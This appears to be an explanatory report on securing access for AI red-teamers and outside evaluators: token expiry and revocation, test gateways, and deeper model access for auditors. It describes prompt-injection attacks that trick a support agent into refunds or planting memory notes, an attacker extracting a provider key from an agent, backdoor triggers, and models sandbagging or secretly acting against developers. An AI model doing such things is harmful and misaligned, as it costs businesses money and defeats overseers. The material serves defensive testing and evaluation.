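Short-lived tokens can support a long test. A series of 2,016 one-hour tokens can cover the European Commission's minimum of 12 weeks. The shop's two human testers, working eight hours a day for ten days, would need about 80 tokens each.

AWS's *Methods to assume a role* lists the credential lifetimes that a large cloud provider offers. Role credentials last one hour by default, with a minimum of 15 minutes. The customer can set a maximum of one to 12 hours for each role. If someone uses one role's credentials to take on another role, the new credentials last an hour at most.

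The customer's maximum doesn't apply to programs on Amazon's rented EC2 machines, which receive new credentials automatically. If the security firm runs its automated tool on one of these machines, each credential soon expires, but the machine always has a valid one. Anyone who takes over the machine effectively has standing access for as long as it runs.

Very short token lifetimes can also make results inaccurate. If a token expires halfway through an attack, a badly written tool may count the error message as a refusal by the agent and report that the attack failed. The tool has to detect the expired token, get a new one and repeat the interrupted step. It has to be able to do this anyway, since the shop may cancel a token at any moment.

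Tokens also have to expire by the time the engagement ends. If the engagement closes at 5 p.m. and a tester gets a one-hour token at 4:55, the token will work until 5:55. The authorization server should instead give that token a lifetime of five minutes.

### Why a revoked token may keep working

Suppose the security firm calls the shop at 9:20 on Monday to report a stolen laptop. The token on the laptop is valid until 10:00. The shop may be able to revoke it sooner, depending on the kind of token it issued.

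A self-contained token carries its own details and the authorization server's signature. The receiving service checks only the signature and expiry time, without contacting the server, so it accepts the token until it expires even if the shop has revoked it. The other common design uses a random string, and the service asks the authorization server what the string allows each time it arrives. From 9:20, the server can reply that it allows nothing. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes both designs. For self-contained tokens, it suggests short lifetimes as one way to handle revocation, and mentions that the servers could instead notify each other, although no standard method for this existed in 2013.

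AuthHero, an open-source login system, issues self-contained access tokens and keeps no record of them. When someone asks it to revoke one, it returns a success code but does nothing, and the token works until it expires. AuthHero's documentation explains this and recommends revoking the refresh token instead, which at least prevents renewal. An engineer who hadn't read the documentation would see the success code and reasonably conclude that a stolen token no longer worked.

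Central lookup adds delay and traffic. If five requests in each of the automated tool's 29,500 conversations need checking, that adds 147,500 lookups, or about 31 a minute over ten eight-hour days. An ordinary server can easily handle that, but a busy shop may not want to look up every real customer's token as well. If the authorization server fails, the other services also have to turn everyone away or stop checking tokens.

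A service can reduce the traffic by remembering each answer for a while. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, the standard for these lookups, points out that a revoked token may then keep working until the service asks again. If the shop's refund service remembers answers for one minute, the thief may get an extra minute. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems remember nothing and accept the extra load. The shop could look up testers' tokens on every request and use self-contained tokens for its customers.

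AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. But AWS checks the underlying permissions at every request, so a customer can make the credentials useless by removing those permissions. For example, the customer can add a rule that rejects all credentials issued before 9:20.

According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, that rule affects everyone who uses the role, so if the two human testers share one, both lose access and need new credentials. It doesn't affect anyone who takes on the role again after 9:20, which could include the thief. The shop should therefore block the stolen laptop from signing in before canceling the old credentials.

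Who approves the access can also matter. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* says that a customer can end an outside company's delegated access immediately, but this doesn't work if the approver used the root user, the account's all-powerful owner login. Root users can approve only requests of four hours or less, but a thief could still do harm in that time.

A tester may hold several tokens, and cancelling one doesn't necessarily cancel the rest. Under token exchange, the token a tester gets at sign-in has no lasting connection to the one they trade it for, so the second can stay valid after the first is cancelled. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft from February, proposes a single request for an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. The shop could send that request as soon as the security firm called.

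### How much a thief can take

Expiry and revocation both limit how long a thief can use a token. If the harm builds up at a steady rate, the loss is at most:

rate of harm × the smaller of (remaining lifetime) and (time to detect + time to revoke)

Suppose the thief has found a message that makes the support agent send refunds to a card the thief chooses. The scope allows 60 conversations an hour and £1 per refund, and the model company charges 10p per conversation, so the shop loses £66 an hour. The shop takes three hours to notice and another five minutes to revoke the token.

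| What the thief has | How long it works | Loss with no daily cap | Loss with the £100 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-hour token with 45 minutes left | 45 minutes | £49.50 | £49.50 |
| A 12-hour token with 11 hours left | 3 hours 5 minutes | £203.50 | £100 |
| A key with no end date | 3 hours 5 minutes | £203.50 | £100 |
| A key with no end date, if the shop takes 14 days to stop it | 14 days | £22,176 | About £1,400 |

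A stolen 12-hour token costs the shop as much as a stolen permanent key if the shop reacts within about three hours. A shorter lifetime helps only if it is shorter than the shop's reaction time. The best argument for expiry is that organisations tend not to know their reaction time in advance, and expiry works even if nobody is paying attention. Such thefts do happen, as when METR had an API key stolen.

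Faster detection has a similar limit. If the shop noticed the theft of the one-hour token within ten minutes and revoked it in five, the loss would fall from £49.50 to £16.50 with central lookup, but would stay at £49.50 with a self-contained token because revocation would have no effect.

In this example, narrowing the scope saves more than shortening the lifetime. If refunds averaged £40 without the £1 limit, the shop would lose £2,406 an hour, or £1,804.50 during the one-hour token's remaining 45 minutes. The refund limit cuts that loss by 97%, while replacing the 12-hour token with the one-hour token cuts the loss by 76%.

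The formula is little reassurance when most of the harm happens at once. If the token let the thief export the customer list, the thief might copy all of it in the first minute, long before even Amazon's shortest credentials would expire. The only remedies are to leave that right out of the scope or to make the list available only in small pieces. Expiry also does not undo lasting harm, such as a planted note about code 77.

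Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who can renew tokens, because they keep access for the rest of the engagement, however short each token's lifetime is. If someone steals a refresh token on Wednesday evening of the first week and nobody notices, they have access for nine days, until the test closes on the second Friday. At £66 an hour, that comes to £14,256, or about £900 with the daily cap.

The shop could require the human testers to use the hardware key again every morning, so that a thief without it would lose access within a day. But the automated tool renews its access with a private key on its own machine, so a thief who controls that machine can keep renewing until somebody notices or the engagement ends.

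## The case for routing all test traffic through a gateway

An organization can detect a thief who keeps renewing tokens only if it can see what people do with them. A gateway makes this possible because every tester's requests pass through it, and it can refuse the next request if something looks wrong.

The people who argue most strongly for routing all test traffic through a gateway also sell gateways. The Hacker News (2025) published a contributed article by the founders of Hackrate, which sells a gateway called HackGATE. They are more concerned with the quality of the testing than with safety. A company that buys a penetration test usually gets a report at the end and can't check how much work went into it. The founders cite a survey in which 65% of respondents relied solely on what the testing firm told them, but they don't name the survey or give its size.

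A gateway matters most to the shop if the report is good news. Suppose the security firm says that none of its 500 attacks produced a wrongful refund. It could have written the same report after trying each attack once instead of the 59 times that a thorough test needs. With a gateway, the shop can count the conversations itself.

### Network gateways

HackerOne sells penetration tests and runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers for the flaws they find. It offers its Gateway, which uses technology from the network company Cloudflare, as an add-on to both. Each researcher installs a small program that connects to the gateway. The gateway checks the identity of both the person and the device, according to Bozdemir and Collins in *Introducing HackerOne Gateway Internal Network Testing*.

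The customer lists the IP addresses, address ranges, web addresses or domains that researchers may reach. Traffic to those destinations goes through the gateway, and the rest of the researcher's traffic takes its normal route, an arrangement called a split tunnel. All test traffic comes from a few fixed addresses, so the customer can open its firewall to them once, without updating it when researchers join or leave. According to HackerOne's *Gateway FAQs*, customers can also restrict access by country, and can pause or resume a researcher's access in seconds. With an earlier version, they had to ask HackerOne to disable the researcher's address.

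These controls are coarse. HackerOne shows researchers their access to a programme as either "Full" or "None". The shop could use the asset list to keep tester A away from the payroll server, but to allow chatting while restricting refunds, it would still need to scope the token or set limits in its own services.

The fixed addresses help staff tell a test from a real attack, but they don't show which tester sent a request. HackerOne withholds researchers' personal IP addresses for compliance reasons, so the customer has to compare its own records with the gateway's. HackerOne's *Gateway* guide recommends matching the source address, web address, request method and time. That should work well on a website with hundreds of pages, but the shop's agent may have only one chat address, which receives every message by the same method, so only the time would differ. If the automated tool holds 370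 conversations an hour with five messages in each, it sends a message about every two seconds. Separate test accounts would identify the tester more reliably. HackerOne also suggests that researchers put their username in a header, a labelled line sent with each request, although a thief could leave it out.

Fixed addresses can also spoil a secret test. Bozdemir and Collins list fewer security alerts as a benefit of the gateway, but the shop wants to know whether its staff would notice 59 wrongful refunds. If an engineer sets the alarms to ignore the gateway's addresses, the staff may miss the refunds only because no alarm went off. The manager and engineer who know about the test should keep the list of addresses to themselves and leave the alarms on.

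Hackrate's *HackGATE* brochure describes a gateway that examines traffic more closely, at the application level. It reads requests as a web application would, so it can classify the kinds of attack they contain. Testers use a substitute web address that leads through the gateway. Hackrate assesses the test afterwards. Its sample *HackGATE Pentest Audit Report*, for an unnamed company, covers the amount of traffic, the variety of techniques, the duration and the share of the application that the testers reached.

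In the sample, the test passes on every count, but its dates are given as June 17 to June 28, 2024, which is 12 days, and the testers are then praised for spending 26 days. The mismatch may just come from a careless template, but a customer should still ask for the underlying logs as well as the verdict. The coverage measure also suits websites better than agents. Hackrate compares the addresses that testers tried with a list of all the addresses in the application's API. If the shop's agent has a single chat address, a tester would reach full coverage by sending one message.

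### AI gateways and virtual keys

A network gateway sits between the tester and the shop's agent, and an AI gateway sits between the agent and the model company. The AI gateway holds the provider key (the API key that the model company issued and uses to bill the shop) and gives out virtual keys that work only at the gateway. Someone who steals a virtual key can't use it directly with the model company, and the shop can cancel it without replacing the provider key.

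LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains how this works in one such gateway. An administrator creates a key and sets which models it may use, how much it may spend, how many requests it may make each minute and when it expires. The administrator can also block the key and unblock it later. The shop would have to translate its own limits into these terms. If a conversation requires five calls to the model, a limit of 60 conversations an hour becomes five requests a minute.

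The shop wanted to cap each tester at £100 a day including refunds, but LiteLLM counts only model charges, so the refund service needs its own daily limit. At 10p per conversation, a £100 budget pays for 1,000 conversations, which a thief working around the clock could finish in under 17 hours. If each one produced a £1 refund, the shop would lose another £1,000 that the gateway never counted.

Virtual keys can also help protect the shop's account with the model company, which may suspend it after seeing hundreds of attack messages. LiteLLM can label each request with a fingerprint of the virtual key that made it, replacing any label the caller supplied. If the model company assesses users individually, it can then block the automated tool without cutting off the shop's customers. This labelling is off by default, and not every provider receives the label.

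LiteLLM documents two mistakes that would undermine these limits. The first is for an engineer with administrator rights to create a tester's key and name themselves as its owner. The key can then inherit those rights, and the tester could use it to create more keys. The shop should restrict the key to model requests. The second mistake is to enforce an expiry rule only when someone creates a key, since a user may be able to remove the date later by editing the key. LiteLLM recommends a policy check that also runs on every edit, with a seven-day maximum as an example.

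The AI gateway itself needs protecting, since it holds the provider key. Anthropic publishes instructions for connecting its coding tool to LiteLLM but warns that it doesn't audit LiteLLM's security.

### A gateway on the tester's side

METR, which is usually the outside tester, runs an AI gateway of its own. AI companies give it access to unreleased models, and it has to show that only authorized staff can use them. In February 2026 METR described three layers of protection: staff sign in to a private network, the addresses for reaching models exist only inside private networks, and an internal proxy checks a token on every request. Researchers can read a model's answers only if they are working on its evaluation, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda".

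METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes a proxy that holds the provider keys and sorts models into groups. Users can call only the models in their groups. If a researcher asks for any other model, they get the same error as for a model that doesn't exist, so nobody can discover an unreleased model by guessing names. The proxy also has a list of the servers that may receive each provider key. Without this list, an administrator could change a model's address to their own server, and the proxy would send the key there.

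This arrangement protects the AI company's model from misuse by METR's staff or by someone who has hacked one of them. But it gives the AI company no independent record, because METR keeps the logs. The shop needs such a record, so it should run its own gateway or hire a company other than the security firm to run it.

### One message through both gateways

Suppose the shop uses a network gateway with HackerOne's features and an AI gateway that combines LiteLLM's features with METR's. At 10:14 on Tuesday, tester A tells the live agent that a colleague has already promised a £100 refund.

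1. The program on the tester's laptop has confirmed who tester A is and that the device is an approved one. If the shop allows only testers in Britain, the network gateway checks the location too.
2. The network gateway checks that the shop hasn't paused tester A and that the chat address is on the asset list. It then forwards the message from one of its fixed addresses and logs the request.
3. The shop's chat service checks the tester's token, including its audience, scope and expiry time.
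4. The agent prepares a request to the model. It recognises the test account and uses tester A's virtual key instead of its usual one.
5. The AI gateway checks that the key is valid and unblocked, that the model is on the key's list, and that the tester still has some of the request and spending limits left.
6. The AI gateway replaces the virtual key with the provider key, confirms that the destination may receive that key, and sends the request to the model company. It logs the user, the model and the amount of text.
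7. The model replies that the agent should refund £100. The agent contacts the refund service, which records the attempted amount and pays £1.

At 10:20 the manager notices a series of refunds and pauses tester A. The network gateway blocks tester A's next message, while the other tester and the automated tool continue working. HackerOne records the pause in an audit log and sends an email about it. A separate switch would take the whole test offline.

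But the agent may still be working on tester A's last message. Its requests to the model come from the shop's server, so the pause on the network gateway doesn't stop them, and the manager also has to block tester A's virtual key. If the agent used one key for everyone, blocking it would also shut out customers. Neither step can recall a refund the agent has already sent to the payment company.

The manager also can't rely on the gateway's logs to know when to press the button. HackerOne's activity page can be 20 minutes behind, and the automated tool could hold more than 120 conversations in that time. The downloadable logs are three or four minutes behind, which is long enough for about 25. So the rate and spending limits have to stop a runaway tool, and the manager can use the logs afterward to work out what happened.

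### What a gateway misses

The checks in the example covered who was asking and how often, but not whether the message would trick the agent, and the log may not show that later. HackerOne's *Gateway Traffic Logs* lists the recorded details, including the sender's email alias, the full web address, the time and whether the gateway allowed the request. Chat messages normally travel in the body of a request, which isn't on the list. The shop would see that tester A had sent something to the chat page at 10:14, but an attack and a question about delivery would leave much the same entry.

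An AI gateway can record more. METR's *Security* page describes two levels of logging. The default summary includes the user, the model and the amount of text, and a full log also stores the text itself. Applied to the shop, the logs would contain the following:

| Event | Network gateway | AI gateway, summary log | AI gateway, full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A's message reaches the model | Sender, time and web address | Key, model and amount of text | The message |
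| The model asks for a £100 refund | Nothing about the amount | Amount of text in the reply | The request and the amount |
| The refund service pays £1 | Nothing | Nothing | Only what the agent later tells the model |
| The agent saves a note about code 77 | Nothing | Nothing that identifies the note | The note, if the model wrote it |

Even the full log doesn't include the payment, because the agent contacts the refund service directly. The shop needs records from its refund service and memory store, marked with the same conversation number as the gateway's entries.

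Some model companies also offer tools that run on their own servers, such as web search. Through these tools, the model might still reach the internet even if the shop blocked every outgoing connection from its isolated copy except the one to the model company. METR's proxy can reject requests that use these tools in its most isolated test runs, but the setting is off by default. The shop should turn the tools off in its copy unless the live agent uses them and the testers need to attack them.

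Testers can also go around a gateway. The shop's chat page is open to the public, so a tester could disconnect from the gateway and attack the page from an ordinary browser. Hackrate suggests making the target reachable only from the gateway's addresses. This suits an isolated copy but would lock customers out of the live agent. The shop could instead accept logins to the ten test accounts only from those addresses. A tester could still open an ordinary customer account at home, but that would break the rules of engagement and give the tester no special access.

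Someone with a provider key can bypass an AI gateway. In its instructions, METR explains how researchers can do this with its proxy by supplying their own key and the model company's address. METR may have good reasons to allow this, but it means that the proxy controls only people who have no other key. In the theft from METR in March, the attacker found an agent that had a provider key, asked it for the key, and could then use the key without a gateway. The shop should keep provider keys out of the agent and let its copy connect only to the gateway, so that even a stolen provider key would be useless from inside the copy.

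Finally, a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. METR's proxy discards log records when it must to avoid slowing down requests. It counts the lost records and shows a dashboard alarm for most kinds of loss, but the alarm doesn't notify anyone. This is reasonable for a research organisation running huge numbers of requests, but a shop that wants evidence for a dispute might prefer to refuse any test message it can't record.

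### Who may read the logs

A full log contains the security firm's methods. The firm's collection of working attacks is part of what it sells, and it may not want to share them with a customer or the company running the gateway. HackerOne lists customers' "own AI/ML projects" among the uses for its traffic logs. The risk is greater for capability evaluators. A developer who obtained their unpublished test questions could train a model on them, and the model's later scores would be misleading.

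If the agent keeps its conversations, the shop can read the attacks there with or without a gateway, so the objection is weaker against the shop than it might seem. A gateway also lets its operator read the attacks, and the operator may be a competitor. HackerOne, for example, sells its own penetration tests.

One answer is to record less. Cloudflare lets its customers log only blocked requests, or nothing at all. Logging only blocked requests would be a poor choice for the shop, because the messages that cause wrongful refunds are ones the gateway allowed. METR's summary log is a better compromise, because it would let the shop count the firm's requests and see who made them without storing any attacks.

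The shop could also store the full text but limit who can read it. METR's software can lock the stored text so that only named emergency accounts have access. Researchers can look up only their own past requests, and managers get no extra access. The summary log is less protected, because anyone with general permission to read logs in the same cloud account can open it. HackerOne records who requests a download of its traffic logs, so a security firm could ask to see that record.

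Short retention helps too, but the parties have to agree on it explicitly. The earlier version of HackerOne's gateway captured all traffic and kept it for 12 months after a programme ended. METR's software deletes many of its logs after 14 days by default, but keeps the proxy's summary log indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. Deleting logs early can also remove evidence that is needed later. Anthropic found its January incident in August by searching old transcripts, which a 14-day limit would have destroyed.

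The shop could keep the summary log for a year, in case a customer complains about a refund or a forgotten account becomes active. The full text could stay locked during the test unless both the shop and the security firm agree to open it or there is an emergency. The shop would delete the full text on an agreed date, perhaps 90 days after the firm delivers its report, which leaves time to reproduce the flaws and settle any argument about what the testers did.

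## The case for giving evaluators deeper and longer access

Gateways and short-lived tokens limit what outside testers can do, but capability evaluators worry that their access is already too limited. If a company only lets them send messages to a model for a week, they may miss dangers that a better test would have found, and the company may release the model as a result. Charnock and colleagues call such a miss a false negative. They argue that developers could give evaluators much more access and still protect their secrets, mostly with safeguards that other industries already use.

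The argument is aimed at companies that train models. The shop only rents its model, so it can't give evaluators access to the model's internals. But it depends on the results of evaluators' testing, because a flaw in the model would affect every business that rents it.

### What each depth of access can reveal

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the model behind the shop's agent has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. With black-box access, the evaluator can send messages and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. If the phrase is three words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases. Trying them all at a million a day would take more than 2,700 years. Real evaluators search more cleverly, but they still test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their results depend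 on which messages they think to send.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each fragment of text. Suppose a forbidden answer is four fragments long, and the model gives each fragment a one in ten chance of following the ones before it. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the developer's interface can score text supplied by the evaluator, a single request gives the exact probability. This works only when the evaluator can write out the answer in advance. A model could word a plan for a cyberattack in many ways, so the evaluator would still have to collect and read a lot of answers.

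Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples that the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so evaluators can estimate more reliably the most the model could do for someone who misuses it.

White-box access gives evaluators full use of a model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a message) and gradients (which show how the output would shift if those numbers changed slightly). Evaluators can then calculate, rather than guess, which change would push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also train a probe, a small detector that looks for patterns in the activations, to catch a model that is lying or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

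The claim that evaluators find more with internal access builds on earlier research. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. In 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues presented attacks on a model's input text, its hidden activations and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). According to Charnock and colleagues, attacks on the internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that questioning the model misses entirely. They also cite a study by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), which suggests that probes may help expose sandbagging.

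This evidence has two weaknesses. Stephen Casper co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 papers and the Charnock paper, so they aren't independent. The findings also come from models whose files anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. An evaluator with white-box access can do everything a black-box evaluator can, so it would be surprising if they found less. But nobody has measured how many dangers a week of questioning misses in a commercial model.

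### Three access levels

Companies and evaluators have had no common way to describe what access a test involved. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Answers and written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | The model's standing instructions, risky topics in its training data, a description of its safeguards, assurances about the company's own tests | Harmful answers, ways around the filters |
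| 2, grey-box | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model selects its words, the filters' verdicts | Tool settings, a detailed account of the company's test methods | Clues to the model's size and design, training examples that remove its refusals |
| 3, white-box | Activations, gradients, training towards any goal the evaluator sets, direct use of the filters | What the training data contains, full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters act | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, methods for preparing data, prompts that defeat the safeguards |

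Level 1 will probably reveal only obvious flaws, so the paper suggests it for minor updates and low-risk models. Level 2 lets evaluators design tests for a particular model and test its safeguards rigorously, which suits a model much more capable than the last one. The paper reserves Level 3 for large jumps in ability, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result, and for a future in which better privacy tools make it safe.

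Giving evaluators more information can change their findings even if their access to the model stays the same. If the developer's standing instructions tell a model never to discuss card fraud, an evaluator who can't see them may wrongly conclude that the model knows nothing about it. An evaluator who knows how the developer ran its own tests is also less likely to exaggerate a danger.

METR had roughly Level 1 access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). Through an API, it could question the final model, see its raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

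Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They point out that companies have already offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over word selection, though they don't show that any company has given an outside evaluator all of these at once for an unreleased model. Their account of the levels is also not entirely consistent. Level 1 comes with at least 20 business days, yet they describe its evaluators as having too little time to rerun tests or design new ones. Elsewhere, they expect 20 days to be enough for this.

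### How much time evaluators get

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released them, and Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly rely on public benchmarks and familiar attacks. They rarely have time to write new tests, build the software that lets a model use tools properly, or repeat a test that went wrong.

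Suppose an evaluator has five working days and a set of tests that takes two days to run. If a bug ruins the first run and takes a day to fix, the evaluator can run the tests only once more before having to write the report. That leaves no time to investigate if the second run turns up something strange.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had a similar problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first planned for two days on site. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

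Even six days weren't enough for people to read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong. This is better evidence for longer access than the general argument, because the investigators could describe how the shortage of time had affected their work. More days would have let people check more of the agents' work, though perhaps not all of it.

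Longer access also has drawbacks. The developer's staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer, and a release may have to wait. The developer may keep changing the model during a long test, so the version the evaluators examined isn't the one customers get.

One way to give evaluators longer access is to start it earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside laboratories secure access to early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that a company's own staff may use a dangerous model long before the public does, and that much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the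 model. It wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the developer with the same access as an employee. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't weaken its point about timing.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from auditing practice in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warn against judging a whole company by testing one component. An auditor could examine a model perfectly and still miss that hundreds of employees can copy its files.

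Some evaluators now get more time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no leading company that allowed more than 20 business days of access. By November, OpenAI had agreed to six weeks with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and four months with Apollo.

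### Protecting what evaluators can see

Some of the proposed safeguards are already in use, most commonly confidentiality agreements. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard one, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. But an agreement can't prevent a leak, and an approval clause gives the developer power over criticism.

Developers also use interfaces that keep the weights on their own servers. Most outside testing through an API already works this way, but Charnock and colleagues want the interfaces to offer some grey-box and white-box tools as well. An evaluator who wanted to train a probe might use one like this:

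1. The evaluator sends a set of honest and dishonest statements and names the part of the model to examine.
2. The developer's server runs the model on each statement and records the activations.
3. The server trains the probe and tests it on statements it hasn't seen.
4. The evaluator receives the probe's accuracy and a list of its mistakes, but never the activations or the weights.

The evaluator has to trust that the server ran the right model. An interface's outputs can also still reveal secrets. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone could work out details of a commercial model's architecture from its log-probabilities. Rate limits would make this harder, but they would also hamper honest evaluators.

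The case for several other safeguards rests on experience outside AI. Charnock and colleagues draw on an American government security standard for the idea of temporary accounts that disable themselves, and they cite no AI evaluation that has used such accounts. The technology is ordinary, so there is little reason to doubt it would work.

Audit trails, such as the logs METR keeps of its staff's requests, discourage copying and help trace a leak, though usually after it has caused harm.

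Narrow scope, also called least privilege, can hinder investigators, who may not know which file matters until they have read it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a partial remedy. Transluce starts with a limited set of models and documents and can ask for more. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

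The more ambitious privacy tools aren't ready for large evaluations. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where an evaluator's test could run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a fact about its data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues expect both will have to become more efficient and easier to operate. Brundage and colleagues suggest another approach, in which an AI system summarises documents too sensitive to share. Greenblatt's experience with AI analysis is a reason for caution, because an evaluator who sees only the summary can't check what it left out.

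### Working inside the developer's offices

A developer that won't let confidential material leave its premises can give evaluators access to it on site. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Soni and Mehraj report for Reuters that each organisation sent one researcher to the pilot. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

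These rules protect against theft better than most credentials do. Someone who broke into METR's systems during the pilot, as attackers had in March, would not have found OpenAI's code on METR's laptops. Access also ends when the researcher goes home each evening, which limits how long it lasts much as a short token lifetime would.

The drawback is the staff time needed for supervision. If OpenAI applied the same rule to Apollo's team of six and assigned one employee to escort everyone, that employee would have little time for anything else for four months. The pilot covered only 16 weekdays, so it provides little evidence of how the arrangement would work over a longer period.

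OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose those redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations, so readers of the summary can't judge how much is missing. METR and Redwood both expect more openness in future.

The agreements OpenAI announced in November are more generous in some respects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on what the team may see.

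| | METR and Redwood | Transluce | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher each, three weeks | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | Six people, four months |
| What they can examine | Internal code and documentation | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Relevant code and data, results of training runs, answers from models still in training |
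| Whom they can ask | Some technical staff | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Staff OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| What they can publish | A broad summary, after redaction | A report, after redaction, with no results on unreleased models | Two reports, after redaction |
| Can they explain the effect of redactions? | Not independently | Yes | Yes |

Apollo's terms don't fit neatly into the three access levels. Its researchers can study training data and code, which is close to Level 3 information, but UA.News describes their access to the models as sending queries, which is black-box access. The reverse may be true of Goodfire, which will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, the assessor with the deepest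 access to the models' internals has the least public role.

OpenAI describes the arrangements as deep access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers resources including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessor needs. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that.

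Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

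Apollo's complaint is more serious because it concerns whether the work can answer its main question. Apollo wants to know whether models might secretly act against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo's head of research, OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A clean result from that part would be weak evidence about the rest, so Apollo may finish four months of work without a firm conclusion.

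### Whether evaluators would carry secrets to rivals

The companies have a reason for these limits. A locked-down laptop can't stop an evaluator from remembering what they learned during months inside OpenAI. A researcher who knows that a training method failed at one company may find it hard to stay silent while a rival's engineers prepare to try it.

Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI raised this concern in their talks with evaluators. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

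Evaluators and their supporters reply that other professions manage the same risk. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers. They recommend showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want cooling-off periods before people can move from an auditor to an AI company, or vice versa. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

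The comparison with financial auditors is only partly reassuring. Charnock and colleagues themselves cite research on companies that worry about sharing an audit partner with a competitor, so the other professions haven't solved the problem. An AI company may also lose more from one remark about a training method than most companies would from a remark about their accounts.

A ban on simultaneous work would be stricter if it covered whole organisations rather than individuals. If it covered only individuals, a large evaluator could send a different team to each company, though it would need to hire more people in a field with few specialists. If it covered organisations, no evaluator could place staff inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once to compare them, as METR did with less access in the spring.

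Protecting secrets can also become a way to control the findings. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company regards as a trade secret may be what shows how risky its model is. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unflattering. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation wouldn't leave such decisions to the company.

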